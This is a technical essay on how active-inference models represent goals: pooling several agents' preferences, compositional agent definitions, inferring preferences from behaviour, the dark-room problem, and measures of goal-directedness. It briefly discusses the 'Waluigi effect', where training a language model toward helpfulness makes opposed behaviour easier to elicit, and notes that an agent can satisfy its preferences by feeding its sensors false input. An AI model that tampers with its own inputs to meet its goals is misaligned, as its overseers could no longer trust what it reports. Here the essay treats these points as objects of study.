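7. In a version of the model small enough to solve exactly, rank all the policies by the sum of the components' scores and again by the score of the whole. Any pair of policies that changes places points to a correlation, a repeated goal or a lost scale that the earlier steps missed.

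## Combining the preferences of several agents

When one designer builds every component, a conflict between preferences is a mistake to correct. Separate agents can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben share a heater with three settings: cool, mild and hot. Ana's preferences over the settings are (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) and Ben's are (0.01, 0.39, 0.6). A controller that acts for both of them needs a single preference distribution, and there are three common ways to compute one:

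- The average adds the two probabilities for each setting and divides by two.
- The geometric average multiplies them, takes the square root and normalises.
- The product multiplies them and normalises.

Log preferences act as rewards, so the product adds Ana's and Ben's rewards. The geometric average takes the mean of their rewards, so it is the same as the product at half the precision.

| | Average | Geometric average | Product |
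|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for mild | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Risk of choosing mild | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Risk of a coin toss between cool and hot | 0.49 | 1.26 | 2.62 |

If the controller observes the setting perfectly, its expected free energy (EFE) equals the risk. With the averaged preferences, it would toss a coin between cool and hot rather than choose mild. Ana and Ben would both prefer mild, because each of them has a risk of 0.94 for mild and 1.86 for the coin toss. This mismatch is partly due to the EFE, since a controller that maximised expected log preference would choose mild under all three rules.

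### What the theory of opinion pooling says

Philosophers and statisticians have studied these rules mainly as ways to combine people's opinions about facts. Dietrich and List (2014) review the arguments for each rule in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. The argument for averaging uses two axioms. Independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity requires the group to adopt any distribution that all its members share. With more than two possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy both.

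Independence prevents anyone from changing the group's probability for one event by adding other events to the list or removing them. The product and the geometric average don't prevent this. Suppose the controller's model combines cool and hot into a single outcome, "extreme". Ana and Ben now have identical preferences, 0.39 for mild and 0.61 for extreme. The probability of mild falls from 0.93 to 0.29 under the product and from 0.72 to 0.39 under the geometric average. Under the average, it is 0.39 in both models.

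But this stability is also why averaging misses the compromise. Mild is attractive because each agent strongly dislikes the other's favourite, but under independence the group cannot use that information when it sets the probability of mild.

Dietrich and List also object that averaging can create connections that no member believes in. Averaging preferences can do the same. Suppose Ana wants each of two lamps to be on with probability 0.9, Ben wants each to be on with probability 0.1, and neither cares whether the lamps match. The average gives 0.41 to both on, 0.41 to both off and only 0.09 to each way of having one on. It therefore penalises having exactly one lamp on, even though that would be a reasonable compromise. The geometric average gives all four combinations 0.25. Geometric and multiplicative pooling can also create connections between events, but not between two variables that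 every member treats as independent, as Ana and Ben do with the lamps.

The product violates unanimity. If Ana and Ben both had preferences of 0.7 and 0.3 over two outcomes, the normalized product would be 0.84 and 0.16. For opinions, Dietrich and List say that the choice between the product and the geometric average depends on whether the members have private or shared information. Two people who reach the same conclusion should be more confident together only if their evidence is separate.

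Something roughly similar is true of preferences. If Ana and Ben both dislike the hot setting because of the same heating bill, the product subtracts the bill twice and the geometric average subtracts it once. If the hot setting would give each of them a headache, both headaches count, so adding the rewards makes more sense.

The parallel is limited because opinion pooling aims to get the facts right, and Ana and Ben don't disagree about any facts. In a separate paper, Dietrich and List show that axioms of the same kind, independence and the preservation of consensus, lead to averaging for probabilities but to dictatorship for preferences. The dictatorship result applies to rankings, whereas a preference distribution also represents how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. The designer can therefore avoid dictatorship, but only by assuming that Ana's and Ben's strengths of preference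 are on the same scale.

An error in that scale can change the product a lot. If Ana lowers her figure for hot from 0.01 to 0.0001 and adds the difference to mild, the product's preference for hot falls from 0.037 to 0.0004, while the arithmetic average barely changes. If she lowered her figure to zero, she would veto hot under both the product and the geometric average, so agents who know the rule have a reason to exaggerate.

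### Whether the members gain by joining

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) develop a theory of agents made up of other agents, using a geometric average to combine the members' preferences. As in active inference, they treat an agent as a probability distribution over the outcomes it favours, and they define its utility as the logarithm of that distribution. The group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that sum to one. The group's preferences therefore follow from those of its members, but someone still has to choose the weights.

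A member with distribution P_i benefits from joining a group with distribution P if its expected utility rises, which means that this difference is positive:

Δ_i = E_P[ln P_i] − E_{P_i}[ln P_i]

Lee and colleagues prove that two agents with different preferences over two outcomes can't both benefit from combining their preferences. With an arithmetic average, no member of a group can benefit without another losing, however many outcomes there are. With a geometric average and three or more outcomes, all the members can benefit, but some sets of agents are incompatible whatever the weights.

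Ana and Ben are incompatible. Each has an expected utility of −0.72 alone and −1.40 under the geometric average. Even if mild were certain, each would get only −0.94, still below −0.72. But if Ana's preferences were (0.3, 0.699, 0.001) and Ben's were the mirror image, the geometric average would assign mild a probability of 0.95, and each agent's expected utility would rise from −0.62 to −0.53.

These gains depend on how an agent behaves alone. The definition assumes that Ana by herself would get a random setting drawn from her own preferences, so that she would sometimes end up with a setting she dislikes. If she could simply choose her favourite, no group could improve on that. Lee and colleagues also show that

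Δ_i = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL[P ‖ P_i]

The last term is the agent's risk, which is lowest when the agent matches its own distribution. An agent that has minimised its risk can therefore only increase it by joining a group with a different distribution. In the favourable example, Ana's risk rises from 0 to 0.31, and she benefits under the paper's definition only because the group's outcomes are more predictable than her own.

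The theory fits well with nested groups. If a member is itself a group, replacing it with its own members leaves the overall distribution unchanged, provided that their weights add up to the weight it had. But an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its parts loses. The members' preferences also can't be worked out from the group's. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is the geometric average of the distributions of any chosen number of different agents, from two up, so an even preference between two outcomes could come from members who disagree strongly or mildly.

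The paper applies the theory to the "Waluigi effect" in language models, where training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. It models the trained system as a pool of personas. If training raises the weight of a benevolent persona but keeps the overall distribution almost the same, an opposed persona must gain weight to offset the increase. This follows only if no other benevolent persona loses weight instead. The paper offers the result as a theoretical baseline and does not identify such personas inside a real model.

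### A manager for several agents

Pooling uses only the members' preferences, but the members of a real group also exchange information and act on its behalf. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) describes how to join such agents into one, using the category theory behind the string diagrams in Tull and colleagues' paper, which Smithe co-wrote.

Each system has an interface, which lists its possible outputs and, for each output, the inputs it can then receive. The inputs can depend on the output, as when a person who closes their eyes changes what they can sense. A generative model has predicted observations as outputs and actions as inputs. The agent also has a controller, whose interface is the reverse: it receives observations and produces actions. Definition A1 says that an agent is a generative model together with such a controller. The controller's own state is a belief about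 the model's hidden state, and it has two jobs:

- Its inference process turns the present belief and a new observation into a new belief.
- Its policy turns the belief and the observation into an action.

Definition B1 extends this to agents that contain other agents. A manager has a model and a controller too, but its interface has an inner side for the lower agents and an outer side for the rest of the world. When the manager and the lower agents join, four kinds of information pass between them:

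| What passes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| An action for each lower agent | Manager's model | Lower agents' transition models |
| Predicted observations | Lower agents' models | Manager's transition model |
| Generated observations | Manager | Lower agents' policies and inference |
| Chosen actions | Lower agents' policies | Manager's policy and inference |

The first two rows connect the models, so that the group can predict its future, and the last two connect the controllers. The result has a single outer interface that hides the internal exchange, so it can serve as a lower agent for another manager. Smithe says the construction can in principle be fully automated.

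Suppose a building's control system manages Ana and Ben. They send temperature requests up to it as actions, and it sends down their observations, such as the current temperature. It then chooses the heater setting by its own policy. The definition doesn't restrict that policy, so the manager could choose a mild temperature, toss a coin or always follow Ana's request.

No preferences appear in the table because neither definition lists them as a component. Smithe notes that active inference selects actions by minimising expected free energy, so C is somewhere inside the policy. But Definition A1 requires only a function from beliefs and observations to actions, so two agents with different preferences and the same policy would count as the same agent. The rules for joining agents therefore can't be used to detect whether their preferences conflict, and a designer who wants to test coherence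 between levels needs information that the definition leaves out. The group's preferences are assumed, because the designer puts them into the manager's policy.

#### Hierarchies and logical goals

Smithe presents the hierarchical models of Friston, Rosch and colleagues as a special case, a chain in which each level's output is a control input for the level below. He leaves the details for the reader to check. In the original models, each level can also set the preferences of the level below. A chain of managers could do the same only if the lower level's policy treated the signal from above as an instruction, and Smithe doesn't explain how it would.

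In the last part of the appendix, Smithe proposes writing goals as logical predicates, which are statements about a system that can be true, false, or true to a degree. A predicate can apply to a system's behaviour as well as its outcomes, so a designer could require an agent to reach one room without ever entering another. The manager could then pass a formal specification down to the agents that carry it out. Because predicates follow the wiring between systems, Smithe expects that designers could judge how far a group satisfies a requirement in different contexts. He compares this to finding the fixed points of a combined system from the fixed points of its parts and how the parts interact.

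Predicates would make some disagreements easy to find. If Ana accepts cool or mild and Ben accepts mild or hot, only mild satisfies both. If Ana accepts only cool and Ben only hot, no setting satisfies both, and the designer can see this before running the system. If predicates can be true to a degree, one natural way to combine two of them is to multiply their degrees of truth, which is the product rule without the normalisation.

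However, Smithe develops the logic of goals much less than the agents themselves. The paper defines interfaces, generative models, agents and managers, but gives only one basic example of the logic, in which the predicate on a generative model is a prior over its states. Smithe says more expressive versions are possible. The paper contains no worked example of a goal, no rule for combining the goals of several agents and no experiment. Smithe calls it an announcement of work in progress and promises a full paper "soon". St Clere Smithe and Perin's later *AutoBayes* doesn't supply the logic of goals.

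### Goals in an earlier definition

*Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2022), an earlier paper by the same author, places goals differently. It starts from statistical games. A statistical game consists of a channel that makes predictions, a way to update beliefs from observations, and a fitness function that measures how well this works in a given context. The fitness function might be the free energy. Definition 4.11 defines an "active inference doctrine" as a rule that turns each game into a dynamical system that plays it. Under this rule, joining two games and then turning the result into a system must agree with turning each game into a system and then joining the systems.

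This definition doesn't include preferences either. In the paper's examples, the fitness function measures the quality of the agent's inference rather than encoding preferences. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, Smithe's thesis, describes its own related doctrines of approximate inference as "inherently perceptual".

Goals enter only in the examples, through the prior. If a system has a confident prior that its temperature is within a healthy range, it can reduce its free energy more easily by moving somewhere suitable than by revising its beliefs. Smithe uses this as a simple model of homeostasis, but warns that a completely certain prior would make the system's actions independent of the real state of the world. The model follows the older practice of using one distribution as both forecast and preference, which distorts the system's beliefs.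 Smithe also has reservations about recovering optimal plans this way, because the designer has to encode the expected loss of each policy in the prior, which he calls "a large amount of information to push into an unstructured distribution over numbers".

This approach derives something about the group from its members. In one example, Smithe builds a model of a corporation from the models of its employees and their pattern of interaction. In another, each cell has a prior about the chemical signals it should receive from its neighbours, and the cells arrange themselves into a pattern as each reduces its own free energy, though the designer chose priors that fit together.

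When agents' priors conflict, the agent with the most precise prior has the most influence. Suppose two agents share a room and have Gaussian priors over its temperature, centred on 18°C and 24°C. The sum of their squared errors, each weighted by the agent's precision, is lowest at 21°C if the priors are equally precise and at 22.5°C if the second is three times as precise. The product rule gives the same result.

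Smithe acknowledges in Remark 4.13 that the definition treats each game as a self-contained unit and ignores how games themselves are composed, and leaves that to later work. In *Compositional Active Inference II*, Smithe (2022) adds more of the mathematics for inference within a single system and again postpones systems with several interacting agents.

### Groups without a common preference

A group can act without a preference distribution of its own, with each member pursuing its own preferences while taking the others into account. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland et al., 2024) develops this idea using game theory. Each agent minimises the divergence between its beliefs about future trajectories and a biased model that represents its preferences. The paper contrasts equilibria, in which each agent minimises its own free energy, with joint minimisation, in which the agents minimise free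 energy together.

An invented game shows how much these can differ. Ana and Ben each choose whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 unit and raises the other person's by 2. Each has preferences proportional to exp(λR) over the four possible outcomes and scores policies by risk. The table gives the probability that each helps.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each minimises their own risk | 27% | 5% |
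| They minimise the sum of their risks | 62% | 82% |

As the preferences become sharper, the selfish pair help less and the cooperative pair help more, although both pairs have the same preferences. The second row also connects equilibria to pooling. Lee and colleagues prove that the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of the members' divergences is the geometric average of the members' distributions. Minimising the sum of the risks therefore amounts to giving the pair a geometric average as its preference distribution. In a free-energy equilibrium, the group has no such distribution, and its behaviour follows from the members' preferences and the rules of the game.

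Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, find the same separation in simulated games, where the agents' preferences come from the game's payoffs. The researchers calculate an expected free energy for the whole group afterwards and report that the agents don't necessarily minimise it. No agent acts on this group score.

In *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups*, Hoey (2021) considers an intermediate case, in which each agent tries to align with both the group and its own model. This can also lead to equilibria, but the agents need something at the group level to align with.

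#### When the group's goal is given

Models of cooperation often start with a shared goal. In *Interactive inference* (2022), two agents carry out a joint task with four possible goals: "blue, blue", "blue, red", "red, blue" and "red, red". The modellers specify the goal for the pair, and each agent must infer which of the four it is. Each agent starts with some prior knowledge and updates it by watching the other, assuming the other is heading efficiently for its goal. An unsure agent may choose a more informative route over the shortest one.

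This approach explains how two agents can come to agree without speaking, which pooling isn't meant to do. But it treats every disagreement as uncertainty about a fact. If Ana believed the goal was cool and Ben believed it was hot, each would take the other's behaviour as evidence and might change their mind. Neither could represent the possibility that they both understand the situation but want different things.

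*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) proposes a network of people and artificial agents that share beliefs. It bases collective intelligence on "shared narratives and goals". Mahault Albarracin and colleagues call a group's common anticipations "shared protentions", after Edmund Husserl's term for the sense of what is about to happen. Shared expectations could well help a group coordinate, but they give no rule for finding a common goal when members start with opposing ones.

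Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, define a free energy for the group itself. It is the average energy of the coalitions that might form, minus the entropy of the distribution over them divided by a precision β. The distribution that minimises this free energy gives each coalition 𝒞, with energy E(𝒞), a probability proportional to exp(−βE(𝒞)). As β grows, probability concentrates on the coalitions with the highest value in the game.

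The formula has the same form as a preference distribution built from a reward, and the designer likewise has to choose the values that go into it. Any energy function produces a distribution of this kind, so the principle doesn't determine what a coalition is worth. A designer who defines the value of Ana and Ben's coalition as the sum of their rewards has already chosen how to weigh Ana's comfort against Ben's.

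## Judging whether a preference distribution makes a system goal-directed

So far, an agent's goal has been whatever its designer wrote in C. Torresan and colleagues describe the usual view in active inference that an agent is goal-directed when C concentrates probability on some states more than others. Anyone who can read the robot's tables can apply this standard. An animal or a trained neural network has no table labelled C, so an observer has to infer its preferences from its behaviour, and several distributions may fit that behaviour equally well. Even for the robot, a row of numbers seems to count as a goal only if it affects the robot's choices through the results the robot expects from each action.

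### Telling preferences from habits

Suppose two agents each choose between two policies: going left, which always leads to a warm room, and going right, which always leads to a cold one. Both agents can see perfectly which room they are in. The "preference agent" prefers warmth and has no habits. Its C assigns 0.73 to the warm room and 0.27 to the cold one. The "habit agent" usually goes left and doesn't care about the temperature. Its E assigns the same two probabilities to going left and going right.

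| | Preference agent | Habit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Habits (left, right) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Preferences (warm, cold) | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| G (left, right) | 0.31, 1.31 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Probability of going left | 73% | 73% |
| Probability of going left after the rooms are swapped | 27% | 73% |

Only the difference in G affects the plan, so the preference agent's scores are equivalent to 0 and 1. The two agents behave alike, however long an observer watches. But if someone swaps the rooms and both agents learn of it, the preference agent changes its usual direction, while the habit agent keeps going left and now usually ends up in the cold.

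The swap also works for agents that have both habits and preferences. Let r be the odds of going left before the swap and r′ the odds afterwards. If the agent plans by the free-energy formula, then

E(left)/E(right) = √(r r′)

C(warm)/C(cold) = √(r/r′)

In practice, a strong habit can still hide a preference. If the preference agent's habit gave going left a prior probability of 0.999, the agent would go left 99.96% of the time before the swap and 99.73% afterwards. An observer would need to see thousands of choices to notice the difference.

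The test can also mislead. A preference agent that doesn't know about the swap will behave like the habit agent, so the observer needs to know what the agent believes. And if the habit agent can sense which way it is moving, a designer could rewrite its habit as a preference by making its habits equally strong and giving the sensation of moving left a preference of 0.73. The agent would behave as before, with or without the swap. Whether it then has a goal depends on whether we allow goals to be about the agent's own movements.

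### Why the same choices fit different beliefs and desires

*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) considers an experimenter who wants to infer people's beliefs and preferences from their decisions. It relies on the complete class theorem from statistical decision theory. A decision rule assigns an action to each observation, and it is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The theorem states that every admissible rule minimises expected loss for at least one combination of prior beliefs and a loss function, which measures how bad each action is in each state.

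Some set of beliefs and desires therefore always explains an admissible rule, and Daunizeau and colleagues add that there is never only one. Expected loss multiplies probabilities by losses, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Suppose two delivery robots must decide whether to stop for a possible obstacle. Robot A assigns an obstacle a prior probability of 0.5 and weights a crash and a needless stop equally. Robot B assigns a prior probability of 0.1 but weights a crash nine times as heavily as a needless stop. Both stop exactly when the sensor reading is more likely with an obstacle than without one, so they react identically to every reading.

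#### Replacing losses with priors

In *What is value* (2012), Karl Friston and colleagues use this freedom to remove loss functions from the theory. They start with the policy that is optimal for some cost function, and give the agent a prior belief that the world will change as it would under that policy. The agent acts to bring about the observations it considers most likely, so it behaves exactly as the optimal policy would. Costly states become surprising, so the agent avoids them. A second version puts the goal in a prior over the final state and infers the actions that would lead to it.

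The first version saves less work than it appears to, because someone has to find the optimal policy before writing the prior. Friston and colleagues also argue that priors can specify behaviours that no value function can, because differences in value can only drive an agent from worse states to better ones, whereas walking and handwriting are cyclic. That argument holds for values that depend only on the current state, but a designer can also reward movements. An agent rewarded for every clockwise step will go round in circles.

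*What is value* acknowledges that the combination of prior and cost isn't necessarily unique, and suggests that putting everything into the prior resolves this "in one sense". That leaves the agent with one kind of quantity instead of two, but a single prior doesn't record which parts are beliefs and which are desires, and the two should respond differently to evidence. If both delivery robots learn that only 1% of routes have an obstacle, Robot A will stop only for readings at least 99 times as likely with an obstacle as without one. Robot B will stop once they are 11 times as likely, because the news hasn't changed the cost it assigns to a crash. Someone who had merged each robot's beliefs and costs into one prior couldn't have predicted this difference.

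The theorem also applies too broadly to be a test for goals. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) applies it to a class of neural networks and concludes that any network in the class is implicitly performing active inference when it minimises its cost function. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies it to mental illness, where harmful behaviour can be "Bayes optimal" given an unhelpful prior. Looking for that prior may be useful in therapy, but if some prior can be found for nearly any behaviour, finding one is little evidence that the system has a goal.

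#### What experiments can separate

Experimenters face the same problem with real data. When people reach for a target and stop short, they may expect targets to be close, or they may want to avoid overshooting. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) fits a model that includes both possibilities and finds that their estimates are correlated, so the data support either explanation or a mixture. A better method of fitting the model wouldn't separate them, because the ambiguity is in the model.

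Some experimental designs are better at separating the prior from the loss function. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, study tasks in which a person estimates a quantity, such as the angle of a bar. They assume that the loss from an error is some power of its size. If the person's sensory noise stays at one low level, a different prior can usually offset a different power exactly. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, models with different loss functions fitted the data equally well but implied different priors. When the experimenter varies the noise, for instance by showing the bar for different lengths of time, these combinations of prior and loss usually predict different responses, so the experimenter can recover both.

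This result depends on the restricted family of losses. An observer could distinguish the two delivery robots by telling them how common obstacles are, but not by varying the sensor noise, because their thresholds match at every noise level. To identify a goal, an observer therefore needs some assumptions about the forms that beliefs and desires can take, and an intervention that affects the two differently.

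### The dark-room problem

The oldest objection to treating goals as predictions is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

The standard reply, given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that an agent minimises its surprise relative to its own model, not the variety of its sensations. Under most animals' models, which are partly inherited, a long stay in a dark room is very unlikely. To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose a sensor always reads "dark" in the dark room and reads "light" 80% of the time outside.

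| | Dark room | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of readings (entropy) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average surprise if the agent expects light with probability 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Average surprise if the agent expects dark with probability 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.86 |

An agent should leave if it expects light and stay if it expects darkness. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives bats as an example of animals that might reasonably expect to spend long periods in the dark.

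This answers the objection as stated, but it does so by building the preference for light into the model as an expectation. That expectation must then be protected from the learning that improves the agent's other beliefs. Suppose it rests on ten remembered readings, nine light and one dark, and someone then locks the agent in the dark room for 100 readings. If the agent learns in the ordinary way, it will now expect darkness with a probability of 0.92, and its surprise at each dark reading will have fallen from 2.30 to 0.09. It would have no reason to leave when the door opened. The agent on the frozen lake learned its preferences by counting outcomes, without this protection, so it could end up seeking the hole.

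Fixing the preferences prevents this drift but creates other problems. People are often unsure what they want, and a single fixed C cannot represent that uncertainty. A hierarchical agent could fix its deepest preferences, such as those about body temperature, and hold uncertain beliefs about the rest. It would then need evidence about which preferences were right, but the standard model doesn't define what counts as such evidence. An agent with fixed preferences over sensor readings can also satisfy them by feeding its sensors false input.

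#### Curiosity and optimism

*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as several concerns: whether such a broad theory has any empirical content, whether it can specify which surroundings an animal will seek, and whether it can account for exploration as well as the use of what is already known. Appealing to the agent's model helps specify the surroundings, but it makes the concern about empirical content worse. A 2026 review of Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, defends the theory by saying that what an agent minimises has to be assessed case by case. That is reasonable, but it means that the general principle doesn't predict whether a particular animal will leave a dark room.

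Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that useful exploration can't explain everything that draws people out of dark rooms. People dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity, read poetry, and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake.

In one of several replies, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent that minimises expected free energy (EFE) will take curious actions, which lead it out of dark rooms. This is true only while there is something to learn outside. If the agent in the example above has a flat preference over light and dark and already knows the state of the world outside, the dark room has a risk of 0.69 and no ambiguity, while the outside has a risk of 0.19 and an ambiguity of 0.50. Both total 0.69, so a well-informed agent without preferences has no reason to choose one over the other.

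In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that agents predict good outcomes for themselves and act to make those predictions come true. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), call this an elegant answer and illustrate it with a hungry person who predicts a full stomach and can remove the prediction error by eating. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the free-energy principle but rejects this use of "optimism". An agent that seeks dark rooms also expects the outcomes characteristic of it, so optimism in this sense doesn't favour leaving. "Good" has to mean something other than "predicted" to explain why one agent leaves and another stays.

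### Whether desires can be predictions

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". If a belief doesn't match the world, it is mistaken and the person should change it, but a desire that doesn't match gives the person a reason to change the world. A theory that treats desires as predictions needs to explain why some unmet predictions lead people to change their minds and others lead them to act.

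Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that a prediction becomes a goal when the brain gives it such high precision, or weight, that contrary evidence doesn't change it. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it as a person forms habits or adopts the expectations of parents and peers. The order of importance can change, as when a hunger striker lets a learned commitment override the need for food.

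On this account, repetition alone can turn an expectation into a goal. The habit agent would then have a goal, even though it does nothing to stay warm when the rooms change. Precision also can't be the whole difference between belief and desire, since people hold some beliefs with great confidence without acting to make them true. Someone who is certain that a relative will die soon usually hopes to be wrong. And a hungry person believes they are hungry but wants not to be, so they must have two different attitudes to the same fact.

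Colin Klein, also responding to Sun and Firestone, objects that a theory may fit predictions to everything people do without describing how brains produce motivation under their limits of space, speed and energy. In the same way, several theories of grammar can pick out exactly the same sentences, but at most one describes how people produce language. Klein had argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that existing solutions to the dark-room problem within theories of the predictive brain either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press similarly argue in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that an account based only on the mismatch between expectations and reality leaves important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

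These objections are stronger against theories of the brain than against the engineering model, which keeps preferred observations separate from predicted ones. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* calls an agent's prior beliefs about outcomes its "goals or hopes" and says they are not motivationally neutral. This seems to describe the preference distribution, C, better than "prediction" does. The agent doesn't revise C when an outcome fails to occur or use it to forecast anything, so C has the direction of fit of a desire. It is a prediction only in that it is written as a probability distribution. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* also accepts the formal conversion between returns and prior probabilities without taking a position on whether all perception and action are inference.

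### Behaviour aimed at an intended state

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, argue that having preferences over outcomes is not enough for intentional behaviour. They distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

- Reactive behaviour responds to the present situation without predicting the results of actions. Their examples are a thermostat and an agent that looks up the best action in a table of learned values.
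- Sentient behaviour depends on the predicted results of actions. This is ordinary planning with EFE, and they suggest that insects might be capable of it.
- Intentional behaviour aims at a chosen final state, which the agent represents among the hidden states of its model. Mammals might be capable of this.

They define the words narrowly and leave open whether conscious experience could be explained in the same terms.

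An intentional agent needs an additional vector, h, that marks its intended states, and a procedure called inductive planning. The agent works backwards from those states, listing every state from which it could reach one of them in one step, then every state from which it could reach the first list in one step, and so on until a list includes its present state. The previous list contains the states that would bring it closer to the goal. The agent adds a large penalty, H, to any policy that leads to a state outside that list, and its distribution over policies becomes softmax(−G − H).

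The lists record only whether a move is possible, so the agent can search many steps back with little computation. In one 100-state maze, it finds that the goal is 12 steps away and which neighbouring states lie on a shortest route. G still affects its choice among the remaining policies.

#### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

The first experiment imitates one published in 2022, in which researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simplified game of Pong and gave them unpredictable stimulation whenever they missed the ball. Friston and colleagues simulated an agent that started with almost no knowledge of how the game looked and received random input after every miss. After about a minute of simulated time, it began to return the ball, with rallies of up to seven hits, although nobody had given it the goal of hitting the ball. Friston and colleagues explain that the agent learned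 to avoid the states that follow a miss because they are ambiguous.

With flat preferences, noise alone gives an agent no reason to avoid a state. In the dark-room calculation, noise raised the ambiguity of going outside but lowered its risk by the same amount. An agent that avoids noisy states must therefore have another reason, such as uncertainty about the hidden state, which clear readings would help to resolve.

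On a wider and shallower court, the same agent managed rallies of only one to four hits. An agent whose intended states were those in which it hits the ball reached rallies of four to six hits after about a minute, and played fluently after three minutes.

In the second experiment, an agent spent 256 steps exploring a maze and then received a location as its intended state. It also preferred white squares to black ones. With a weak preference (a log odds ratio of 1), it took a shortcut across a black square. With a stronger preference (4), it followed a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares. The agent can therefore combine a destination with preferences about how to get there.

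The last experiment used a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent rearranges four balls on three towers to match a target. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. The agent with preferences over what it saw solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer. The agent with the target as its intended state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more.

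These are large improvements, but they don't show that goals over hidden states are a different kind of goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, every arrangement of the balls looks different, so a preference for one complete view would pick out the same target as an intended state. The agents differ in how they search. Both evaluated G only one step ahead, but the inductive agent also searched up to 64 moves backwards. Dynamic programming with a reward at the intended state would also work backwards from it and find a shortest route, although Friston and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can't explain sentient or intentional behaviour.

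Goals over hidden states make a clearer difference when sensors can mislead, as with a sensor that always reads "warm". Even then, inductive planning requires accurate knowledge of which moves are possible. A move counts as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold. With a threshold of, say, 5%, an agent could choose a short route that works one time in ten over a slightly longer one that always works.

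The definition also excludes some cases that most people would include. On Friston and colleagues' account, a baby can't act intentionally because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. A commentary on their paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, advises readers to focus on what each kind of agent does rather than on the words "reactive", "sentient" and "intentional". It suggests judging all such frameworks by how useful they are for purposes such as controlling or interpreting an agent. This seems the right way to read the distinction. The paper identifies a useful planning method, but an agent may have goals without using it.

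### Measuring goal-directedness from outside

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), does not require the system to contain a preference distribution. An observer proposes a utility function and measures how much better it predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

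A goal alone doesn't predict exact behaviour, since agents can be more or less competent. For every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

π_β(d|s) ∝ exp(β E[U|d, s])

where β measures how reliably the agent pursues U. The observer chooses the β that predicts best, and then computes

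MEG = E[ln π_β(d|s)] − ln(1/n)

where n is the number of possible actions and the average is over what the system actually does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

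Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change MEG, because β adjusts to compensate, but scaling up the reward makes a preference distribution sharper. MEG therefore separates what the agent pursues from how reliably it pursues it, while C combines them. MEG also ignores the sign of the goal, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too.

#### Applying the definitions to the two agents

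For the preference agent and the habit agent, let the utility depend only on whether the agent ends up in the warm room. The last MEG row below assumes that the two room arrangements are equally common and that the agents know which arrangement they are in.

| | Preference agent | Habit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed by the concentration of C | Yes | No |
| Friston and colleagues' category | Sentient | Reactive, in effect |
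| MEG with the original rooms only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| MEG with both arrangements | 0.11 | 0 |

Neither agent is intentional in Friston and colleagues' sense, because neither has an intended state or plans backwards from one. With only the original rooms, MEG is the same for both agents, because it depends only on their behaviour, which is identical. Once the swap is included, a goal of warmth no longer helps to predict the habit agent's behaviour, so MEG gives the same result as the tables, even though it isn't calculated from them.

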